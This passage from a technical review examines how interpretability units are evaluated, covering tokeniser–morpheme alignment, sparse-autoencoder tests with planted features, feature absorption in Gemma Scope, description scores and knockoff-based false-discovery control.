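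Comparing tokenisers within one language avoids most of this. Vemula and colleagues did so for Telugu, Hindi and English, with small models of 8.5 million parameters, not counting the parameters that represent the tokens. For Telugu they built a new reference by running an existing grammatical analyser, discarding words whose parts did not add up to the whole, and checking the rest by hand. This left about 8,000 words, of which they scored roughly 2,000 after excluding those that a tokeniser kept whole. They trained BPE and Unigram-LM in three ways: on plain text, on text that Morfessor had already split, and on text that the grammatical analyser had split. The average scores over all the Telugu tasks for the first two were:

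| Tokeniser | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 50,277 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 66.4 | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| BPE after Morfessor | 68.2 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| Unigram-LM | 73.3 | 74.8 | 77.3 |
| Unigram-LM after Morfessor | 73.7 | 74.1 | 75.6 |

On plain text, the choice of algorithm changed the result by 7 to 12 points. Splitting the text with Morfessor first improved BPE by about 2 points and did not reliably help Unigram-LM. When Vemula and colleagues controlled for the algorithm, alignment still predicted performance on tasks that depend on grammar, such as identifying parts of speech, but not on the other tasks, as one would expect if endings carry grammatical information. They call the finding preliminary. The analysis rests on 18 tokenisers and several statistical tests, and the effect was only just significant (p = 0.033).

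The effect of the algorithm is harder to explain, because neither alignment nor two standard measures of how efficiently a tokeniser compresses text account for it. It is also unusually large. Lopardo and colleagues compared models that differed only in their tokenisers and found a range of at most 8 points within any language, even across 14 very different tokenisers. Their tasks and models were different, so the comparison is rough, but the Telugu set-up may have had an unnoticed problem with BPE.

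Lopardo and colleagues' study is the largest test so far, with 159 models, nine languages and 29 measures of tokeniser quality. Across all the tasks, performance correlated at −0.16 with MorphScore precision, −0.14 with recall and −0.05 with F1. Adding any of these scores to a prediction based on model size explained at most another 1.3% of the variation in performance. The other measures did little better; the strongest correlation was 0.27, with the number of tokens that begin with a space.

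Pooling languages and models can hide real relationships, as one of the study's own measures illustrates. The measure, which doesn't require a linguist, rates a token higher if its letters tend strongly to occur together and many different letters can occur on either side of it. Its correlation with performance was zero over the whole collection, but −0.85 in English among 13 models with at least a billion parameters. In that group, tokenisers whose tokens looked more like natural units tended to belong to models that performed worse. This result may not be general, because another family of models showed no consistent relationship.

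Their tables also allow a direct check of Bostrom and Durrett's recommendation. In one family of English models, all with 350 million parameters and trained on the same text, BPE averaged 46.6, 47.0 and 46.9% on 15 benchmarks at three vocabulary sizes, and Unigram-LM averaged 46.3, 46.2 and 46.4%. Any benefit from Unigram-LM's closer match to English morphemes must have been offset by something else.

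For English, then, the sceptics have the better evidence. The question is still open for languages with long inflected words, because Turkish is the only language of the nine Lopardo and colleagues studied that linguists usually class as agglutinative. An English tokeniser can keep most common words whole, so it never has to split them correctly, but a Turkish verb can have thousands of forms, too many for any vocabulary to hold.

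If morphemes make text easier to predict, a model that learns its tokens while learning to predict text should end up with tokens close to morphemes. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) tested two such designs. The subword segmental language model produced tokens closer to morphemes than those of BPE or WordPiece in several languages, including Turkish and Malayalam, with alignment scores from about 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi. H-Net, which can form tokens that span several words, aligned less well. In Hebrew, the fixed tokenisers were almost perfectly aligned, while the segmental model reached only about 0.63. Morphemes therefore seem to be useful units for some models in some languages, but learning to predict text doesn't automatically produce them.

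## Tests in which the right answer was planted

When tokens don't match morphemes, or latents don't match a protein database, the mismatch may be due to flaws in the reference. Experimenters can rule this out by planting known features and checking whether an SAE finds them.

### How a planted test works

Most of these tests follow the same recipe:

1. Choose the features, each an arrow of length 1, in a space with fewer dimensions than features.
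2. For each sample, switch on a few features at random and give each one a strength.
3. Multiply each active arrow by its strength and add up the results. The sum stands in for a model's activation.
4. Train an SAE on millions of these sums, without using the original arrows.
5. Compare the directions in the SAE's dictionary with the arrows, and the activity of its latents with the record of which features were on.

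The usual measure for directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The usual measure for activity is F1.

An SAE can reconstruct every sample perfectly and still miss a planted feature. Suppose the planted features are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), and each sample contains exactly one of them, at strength 1, with all three equally common. An SAE that may use two latents at once can learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and leave a third latent unused. It then reconstructs c exactly as 0.6a + 0.8b but has no latent for c itself.

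Both measures detect the problem. Features a and b each have a latent with a cosine similarity of 1, while the best latent for c reaches only 0.8. The latent for a is also active whenever c is on, so its recall is 1, its precision is ½ and its F1 is 0.67.

A stricter limit of one latent per sample would help here. An SAE that ignored c would then leave 36% of c's squared length unexplained, so training would push the third latent towards c. But this limit can also be too strict. If a and b are on together, their sum is (1, 1), and the SAE can reconstruct 98% of the sum's squared length using c alone, which misidentifies the active features.

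### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues ran this test with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active in each sample. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the data. They tested TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK relaxes TopK's limit by keeping 20 latents per sample on average rather than in every sample. Matryoshka trains nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the data alone, starting with the first few latents.

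In one setting, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about two-thirds of the variance in the data, which researchers would normally consider fairly good, yet they found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the other setting, some features occurred in about one sample in 16 and others in one in 300,000, because latents in real models also differ greatly in frequency. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. This makes sense because a feature that is rarely on contributes very little to the reconstruction error.

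Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. That is plausible, but they don't test it.

### Partly random autoencoders on real models

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues reasoned that if these scores reflect real features, a trained SAE should clearly beat one with random parts. They built three such baselines:

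- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that decide when a latent is active stay random, apart from a learned threshold.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. The results for BatchTopK on Gemma's layer 12 were:

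| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with 1 latent | Probing with 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The claim that random baselines match trained SAEs is based on the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline matches the trained SAEs on every score. Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing.

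Two of the baselines are also less random than they sound. Both versions with a frozen decoder have an encoder that learns freely, and the encoder determines when a latent is active, which is what probing measures. The soft-frozen directions can also move far from where they start. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

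The frozen encoder, whose latents respond to random combinations of neurons, is the cleanest control. Its best latent for a given concept still predicts that concept with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept. The control did worse on interpretability. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while fully trained latents averaged 0.90.

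The editing test transfers some latents from one city to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One of the frozen SAEs on Llama explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but still scored 0.485. On Llama and on a later layer of Gemma, even the fully trained SAEs scored just 0.51 to 0.53, so only the layer in the table gives an informative comparison with the baselines.

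These experiments are good evidence that the usual scores are weak tests, but much weaker evidence that trained SAEs have learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe them as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Partly random versions of TopK also scored nearly as well as the trained version on Gemma, and the researchers conclude that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact of the simple set-up. That conclusion goes too far, because if these scores can't be used to determine whether an SAE has found the features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them.

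### A benchmark with hierarchy and correlation

Random, independent features imitate language crudely, since a text about golden retrievers is always also about dogs. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and gave them more structure. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. A feature in a tree can be on only if its parent is on, and two children of the same parent are never on together, just as "dog" and "bird" can't both describe one animal. Other features tend to occur together, and a few features are far more common than the rest. On average, 34 features are on at once.

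The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that a real model has more features than any SAE has latents. They use four main measures:

- Explained variance measures reconstruction.
- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different planted feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and then averages the cosine similarities. In the two-dimensional example, this would prevent the latent for b from also counting as a match for c.
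- Uniqueness is the number of different planted features that are the closest match for some latent, divided by the number of latents.
- F1 measures how well each latent's activity matches the feature it resembles most.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores for recovering the planted features (MCC and F1) despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time by taking whichever best fits what remains unexplained, had the best reconstruction but poor recovery scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved but its recovery got worse. It apparently exploits accidental overlaps, in which one feature can stand in for two others together.

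No SAE came close to perfect recovery. Matryoshka's F1 peaked at about 0.88, while probes trained on the labels averaged 0.974. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because each probe had its own threshold, tuned for the highest F1, while any latent above zero counted as active. Tuning the latents' thresholds in the same way would show how much of the gap remains.

The benchmark's design may also explain part of Matryoshka's lead. Matryoshka's nested dictionary favours general features over specific ones, which suits hierarchical data like the benchmark's. Matryoshka stayed ahead on recovery when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied many settings, but the variations they list include one with a deeper hierarchy and none without a hierarchy.

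Korznikov and colleagues got a different ranking when they ran their four SAEs on the same benchmark. With 20 active latents, TopK had an average similarity of 0.64 and Matryoshka came last with 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, and they trained Matryoshka with an extra loss term to revive unused latents. How an SAE is trained may therefore matter as much as its type.

### Why the features go missing

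An SAE has to learn the right directions and work out which of them are present in each sample. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, separated these two tasks. They replaced the SAE's one-pass encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best combination of features for each sample. With the planted directions, the search recovered the active features almost perfectly at every scale they tested. With the directions that an SAE had learned, it fell short of this. The sums therefore contained the necessary information, and the main problem was the directions the SAE had learned.

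Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, show how suddenly dictionary learning can break down. They used 768 dimensions and about 60 active features per sample, gave each SAE as many latents as there were features, and measured the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching. These are the results with equally common features:

| Planted features | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
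| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The ReLU SAE, an older type that uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit, does better than TopK in the larger tests. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that recovery depends on a strict limit.

Choi and colleagues also kept the learned directions and searched for better strengths. For a ReLU SAE with 3,072 features, the correlation between the latents' strengths and the true ones rose from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 features, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, which agrees with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding. Choi and colleagues' own method, ConSDL, searches for the strengths throughout training, so that better strengths lead to better directions. It recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those with very uneven feature frequencies.

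Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, explain why a single pass has trouble with overlapping features. Suppose the grass is wet, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof makes rain more likely and therefore makes the sprinkler less likely, even though the roof is no direct evidence about the sprinkler. Someone who judges each cause by a fixed formula for the total wetness can't make this correction. Vafaii and colleagues prove that most standard encoders have the same limitation whenever two features overlap, because they compute each latent from one fixed weighted sum of the neurons. (TopK is an exception, since whether a latent stays on depends on all the others.)

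The BeFOND method lets latents suppress one another over several steps and speeds up the learning of rare features. On SynthSAEBench, it beat every SAE in the comparison, including on the rarest quarter of the features. BeFOND treats each feature as either on or off, which suits the benchmark because a typical feature's strength varies by only about a tenth of its average before the hierarchy rescales it.

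Vafaii and colleagues also tested BeFOND on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 524,288 latents. It scored 0.83 on causal editing, compared with 0.75 for BatchTopK. On single-latent probing, it led Matryoshka by only 0.789 to 0.774. Partly random SAEs do well on these tests, so adding Korznikov and colleagues' baselines would make the results easier to interpret.

Like Matching Pursuit, ConSDL and BeFOND are more powerful encoders than a single pass, but both improve recovery. Matching Pursuit's apparent overfitting must therefore come from something more specific to it than encoder power, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had suggested as a possible cause.

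### Checking the scores themselves

Planted features can also show which indirect scores are reliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and added a perfect one made from the planted features. He adapted each score to artificial data and checked whether it ranked the SAEs by how well they had recovered the features.

Sparse probing, which predicts a property from a few latents, tracked MCC reasonably well when it used one latent, with a rank correlation of 0.70. With 16 latents, the test was too easy and didn't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

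Spurious correlation removal did much worse. This score measures whether switching off certain latents removes a bias from a classifier, such as the assumption that all doctors are men. It ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones at its standard setting. When Chanin switched off 500 latents instead of ten, the score's correlation with MCC was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Targeted probe perturbation, a related score, had about zero correlation with MCC at its standard setting.

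Chanin could not check automated interpretation or causal editing in this way, because they need real text or a real language model.

### Board positions as labels

Games fall between artificial sums and ordinary text. The model learns from data in the usual way, but the rules determine the exact position after every move. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models, one trained on 20 million random games of Othello and the other on 16 million human games of chess. Both models receive only a list of moves. Earlier researchers had shown that probes can nevertheless read the position from the models' activations, so that information was there for an SAE to find.

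For chess, 768 labels cover every combination of 12 piece types and 64 squares, such as "white knight on f3". Karvonen and colleagues added strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways.

Coverage is the average of the highest F1 scores that any latent achieves for each label. Common labels and the search over many latents inflate it, as they do other best-match scores.

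Board reconstruction is a stricter test. It uses 1,000 games to find latents that identify a particular piece on a particular square with at least 95% precision, then checks whether the positions in 1,000 other games can be rebuilt from those latents alone. A latent that responds only to a particular arrangement of pieces can still help, because the score does not require it to detect every position with that piece on that square.

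Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that both scores depend on the researchers' preconceptions. The researchers know the complete board position, but that doesn't tell them which features the model uses to represent it. A model might represent "my disc on d4" instead of "black disc on d4". A latent for "my disc on d4" would be right about black only when black is to move, so its precision for "black disc on d4" would be about ½, even though it tracks the board perfectly.

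Researchers still use these models. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for example, uses the Othello model to study how to detect rule violations.

### Networks that run a known program

Experimenters can also plant the whole computation. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The program is then a full description of what the network does. But the resulting networks are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that none of their features are in superposition. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from these networks may not carry over to naturally trained models.

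Gupta and colleagues instead trained ordinary-looking networks to follow known programs. An invented example is a program that counts the x's in a string and reports whether the count is odd or even. For "xxa", the count is 2 and the answer is "even". For "xab", the count is 1, and pasting that count into the "xxa" run changes the answer to "odd". Training rewards the network for making the same change when someone copies the activation of the component assigned to counting from the "xab" run into the "xxa" run.

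In an earlier version of this training, components with no role in the program could do part of the computation undetected. Gupta and colleagues prevented this by also swapping the activations of those components and penalising the network if its answer changed. They have released 86 such networks, one of them based on a computation that other researchers had found in GPT-2.

They used 16 of the networks to compare methods that search for the components responsible for a task. ACDC clearly beat node subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas an earlier comparison on real models had been much less clear. They did not test SAEs, because each network performs only one task and has too few features to need superposition. A network trained to run a program with hundreds of variables would test SAEs better than artificial sums, since its activations would come from a working model.

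### Do planted features resemble real ones?

The main objection to planted tests is that experimenters plant whatever they already believe features to be. Usually, each feature is a fixed direction and features combine by addition. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) generates data that satisfy its theory's assumptions exactly. Real models may work differently. Gupta and colleagues mention features that seem to be circular, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of phenomena that nobody has thought to include.

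Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a minimum requirement. SAEs are designed for features that are directions and add up, so an SAE that fails on such data is unlikely to work on a real model, where features may not have this form.

This is a good reply as long as the artificial data are no harder than real activations in other ways. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give a rough rule from the theory of sparse signals. To identify k active features out of n, one needs about k × ln(n/k) dimensions, even when the directions are known. Applying it to three of the tests gives:

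| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Choi and colleagues, largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 3,200 | 16,384 | 12,288 |
| Active per sample | 20 | 34 | 60 |
| Dimensions needed | about 102 | about 210 | about 319 |
| Dimensions available | 100 | 768 | 768 |
| Typical similarity of a feature to its nearest neighbour | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Korznikov and colleagues' test is at the limit of what is possible, while the other two are well within it. Their test has 32 features per dimension because real SAEs often have 32 latents per dimension, but overlap depends much more on the number of dimensions than on this ratio. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 73,728 random directions would have a typical nearest-neighbour similarity of only about 0.09. TopK's 99.9% proves that the directions in the test could be found, so the other three SAEs did fail. But their failure in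 such a crowded space is limited evidence about how SAEs perform on Gemma. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise finds that SAEs generally can't recover every planted feature unless the features are extremely sparse.

The reply also applies only to failures, because an SAE that succeeds on artificial data may still fail on a real model. The best type of SAE also depends on how the data are generated. TopK beat three other types on Korznikov and colleagues' data but lost to a ReLU SAE on Choi and colleagues'. As Choi and colleagues write, it is unclear which setting best reflects real activations. ConSDL succeeded across many settings, which is more reassuring than a win on one benchmark, but all 16 of its settings assume that features are fixed directions.

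## Why the features of ordinary language models are hard to check

Researchers most want to check the features of models trained on ordinary text, such as Gemma and Llama. Nobody planted those features, and text has no reference database like Swiss-Prot. For a few properties, such as spelling, a simple rule gives the right answers, and tests of these properties have exposed errors that are otherwise easy to miss. For everything else, researchers rely on indirect evidence, which has not even settled whether neurons or SAE latents are the better units.

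### What text lacks

Nobody has a finite list of the concepts that a text can contain. Peng and colleagues collect some descriptions researchers have given to latents. For general text, these include "visual deficits", "everything's bigger in Texas" and "something that ends in 'it'". For speeches to the US Congress, they include postal reform, North Dakota and people named Katie or Kathryn. Someone compiling a reference list in advance might include North Dakota but probably not people named Katie, so a good latent for Katie would count as an error. Chemists have no canonical list of functional groups either, but a program can check every molecule for every group on their competing lists.

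Concepts also have no correct level of detail. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with separate latents for tokens that begin with a small l and a capital L. Whether these are one feature or two depends on what the researcher wants to know. The paper also mentions an experiment that trained a second SAE on the dictionary of a first and divided a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The first SAE would match a reference list that contains "Einstein" better, while the second would better match one that contains "physicist".

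The right size for a feature may even change with the size of the network. Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes training versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

People or language models label a unit after seeing what activates it, so they can adjust the label until it fits. The neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars was for years the standard example of an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata, who helped to make it famous, now describes it as a detector of V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and round shapes inhibit it, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The new label may well be right,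 and an experimenter could test it by measuring the neuron's precision and recall on drawings of V shapes and other shapes. But researchers counted the same neuron as evidence for arbitrary mixing in 2020 and against it in 2026.

Text offers fewer tests of this kind. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Cammarata on another neuron, which tracks the feeling of vindication when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. No program can find every passage that expresses this feeling, and two readers would disagree about many of them.

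Finally, when a search for a concept fails, the method may be at fault, or the model may organise concepts differently from the researcher. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a loop. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, and a latent points towards Wednesday and is active when its value is above zero. Tuesday and Thursday are each 51 degrees away, where the latent's value is 0.62, so it is active on all three days and has a precision of 1/3 as a detector of Wednesday. A researcher with a list of seven separate days would call it a poor latent, although it reflects the model's own arrangement. With higher thresholds, an SAE could learn one latent for each day. These latents would match the researcher's list perfectly but would not show that the model places Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday.

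### Properties that a rule can label

Some properties avoid most of these problems because a program can determine them. A program can find the first letter of a word, check whether a sum is correct, or parse code to find which loop a line belongs to. One latent on Peng and colleagues' list responds to two-digit numbers from 10 to 20, and a program can check that description against every number in a corpus.

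Grammatical number works similarly, because the subject of an English sentence usually determines whether the verb is "walks" or "walk". Arora and colleagues used a standard test of this agreement and found that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's choice of verb form.

These labels exist before anyone looks at a latent, and their level of detail is fixed. But they cover little of what researchers hope to find. No rule can label deception, for instance. The labels are mainly useful for showing how an SAE can go wrong in cases where the right answer is known.

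### A latent for words that start with S

The best example comes from Chanin and colleagues' work on first letters. The word "short" is a single token, so a model has to learn from other text that the word starts with S. Gemma-2-2B has learned this, and after examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", it can complete the same sentence for a new word.

Chanin and colleagues took the model's activations at the new word and trained a probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the words, then tested it on the rest. They then examined Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published collection of SAEs. For each letter they picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's, and usually one or two latents clearly stood out.

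No SAE did as well as the probes. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents had high precision but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents, they found more words but also had more false alarms.

Latent 6510 in layer 3 seems to stand for "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. Yet it is inactive on the word "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Latent 1085 is active instead, and it responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

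Latent 1085 also carries the information that "short" starts with S. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 typically does on the words that activate it, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with two interventions, measuring how much higher the model scored the correct letter than the other letters on average. Switching off latent 1085 reduced this gap far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe's direction, switching off what remained had no significant effect.

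They call this feature absorption, and it follows from the way SAEs are trained. "Short" always starts with S, so an SAE with separate latents for the word and the letter has to activate both. It can activate only one if it adds the letter's direction to the word's latent. In an artificial test, Chanin and colleagues planted a general feature in 25% of the samples and a specific one in 5%, and the specific feature never appeared without the general one. Each had strength 1, and their directions were at right angles. The arithmetic below assumes that every direction in the SAE's dictionary has length 1.

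| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| General feature alone (20% of samples) | general latent, strength 1 | general latent, strength 1 |
| Both features (5% of samples) | both latents, total strength 2 | specific latent only, strength 1.41 |
| Average total strength | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| General latent's recall | 100% | 80% |

Both solutions reconstruct every sample perfectly, so an SAE penalized for total strength does better with absorption. Chanin and colleagues' SAE learned the solution with absorption. When the same features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them all.

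A researcher who looked only at the words that activate latent 6510 would see mostly words that start with S and would have no reason to think of "short". The label has to come from outside the SAE, because the errors are cases where the latent fails to activate. Absorption also differs from a harmless split, such as one latent for small l and another for capital L, where the two latents together still cover the letter and both are easy to recognise.

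To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first allowed for such splits by adding latents to a combined detector as long as each one raised its F1 by more than 0.03. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of these latents. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction.

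Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for two other models. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. The true rate is probably higher, since the measure ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed letter or where the main latent is only weakly active. The measure also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later position in the text.

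The SAE is probably wrong about "short", because the second intervention suggests that the model uses its general S feature for this word. The part of latent 1085 that affects the spelling lies along the direction that the probe found for S words in general. Chanin and colleagues could establish this only because they had a probe, which they could train only because they had labels. A latent for deceptive behaviour might have similar gaps, but nobody has labels that would reveal them.

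### Scores for descriptions

When researchers have no labels, they most often rely on scores for automatic descriptions of latents. These scores are a poor guide to what a model has learned. The usual average scores often failed to distinguish SAEs trained on transformers with random weights from SAEs trained on real models. Traces of the input survive in a random network, as they do in untrained chemical models, so an SAE can still find a latent for the word "dog", which is very easy to describe. Some latents in the trained models clearly depended on learned computation, but the average scores did not reveal this.

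The scores also depend little on how much data the SAE was trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the description score was 0.703 at 5 million tokens and 0.712 at 500 million. The SAE trained on 500 million tokens had about 1,300 of its 16,384 latents active on each token, so it was hardly sparse, but its latents still seemed describable.

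Ghosh and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on random data with SAEs trained on data chosen to be as varied as possible. The SAEs trained on varied data got higher description scores in 79% of the comparisons, but they generally reconstructed the activations less well. So a higher description score doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful dictionary.

A description of what activates a unit can also leave out what the unit does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that makes the model more likely to write "John" when prompted for either a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) or the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of the neuron doesn't mention John.

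Better descriptions are possible. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons before describing them. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. But random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "American geography" would also score well, because few random passages are about American geography. A better test would use passages about Utah, which fit that description but should not activate the neuron.

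In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Of the damage from switching the neuron off that such a simulation could repair, it repaired 73%. This shows that the description captures much of what matters in the neuron's strong activations, but not that the neuron is the right thing to describe, rather than a group of neurons or a direction across many of them.

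### Switching units off

Interventions show whether a unit affects the model's output, but they are less useful for identifying what it represents. For example, latent 1085 stands for one word and has absorbed the information that the word starts with S. Someone who switched it off and measured only the effect on the first letter might wrongly conclude that it stands for "starts with S".

Many different units can also pass the same tests. Some of Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs, for example, passed tests of causal editing. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.657 on a similar test, and one trained on 500 million scored 0.641. If very different SAEs allow equally good edits, a successful edit can't show which SAE learned the model's own units.

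A direction can have an effect just by overlapping with something the model uses. Interventions can therefore rule out a latent that has no influence, provided that no other part of the network compensates for its removal. They can also test a specific prediction, for example that changing the feature for grammatical number will change "walks" to "walk" and leave the rest of the sentence alone. A random direction is less likely to satisfy a more precise prediction, but precise predictions are easiest to make for the few properties that a rule can label.

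### Controlling false discoveries

Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any property by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addressed this with knockoffs, a method statisticians developed for problems such as finding the genes associated with a disease.

The idea is to give every latent a fake competitor. A program generates an artificial copy of each latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own with the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the real latents and the copies together. Each latent's score W is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight:

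W = |weight of latent| − |weight of copy|

A useless latent is as likely to do worse than its copy as to do better, so the number of strongly negative scores can be used to estimate how many of the strongly positive ones are due to luck. If 20 latents score above 0.5 and one scores below −0.5, about one of the 20 is probably useless. The method adds one to this count for safety, so the estimated share of false discoveries is (1 + 1)/20, or 10%. It uses the lowest threshold that keeps this share within a chosen limit.

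Enkhbayar applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents on average, out of 32,768, and selected 129 with a limit of 10%. The threshold was 0.158, so at most 11 latents can have scored below −0.158.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The method doesn't support the second conclusion. It limits false discoveries, but the latents it leaves out may be too weakly associated with sentiment to detect. A latent for film directors could also be a real feature of the model but be unrelated to whether a review is positive.

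Useless latents should produce very negative scores by chance, and the method relies on these scores to estimate its error rate, but the paper also treats the most negative ones as a sign of misleading latents. The 10% limit applies to the average share of false latents over many repetitions. Enkhbayar reports a single repetition, so the limit does not guarantee, contrary to what the paper suggests, that at most 10% of these 129 latents are false.

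Another problem with the copies is that Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, although SAE latents are zero most of the time. One of the highest-scoring latents was active on only 5% of the sentences, while a normally distributed copy is almost never exactly zero. A useless latent and its copy are therefore not interchangeable, and the guarantee requires that they are. Testing the method on simulated labels with a known connection to a few latents would show how much this matters.

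Even with better copies, knockoffs could show only that a latent is associated with a labelled property beyond what the other tested latents explain, which is a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. They can't show that the model uses the latent, or that the latent is a whole feature rather than half of one. They also need labels, so they can't replace a reference where none exists.

### Agreement between training runs

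If latents correspond to features of the model, retraining an SAE from a different random start should produce the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different starts learned substantially different latents.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that recur across runs account for most of an SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, however, they occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they are not pure noise.

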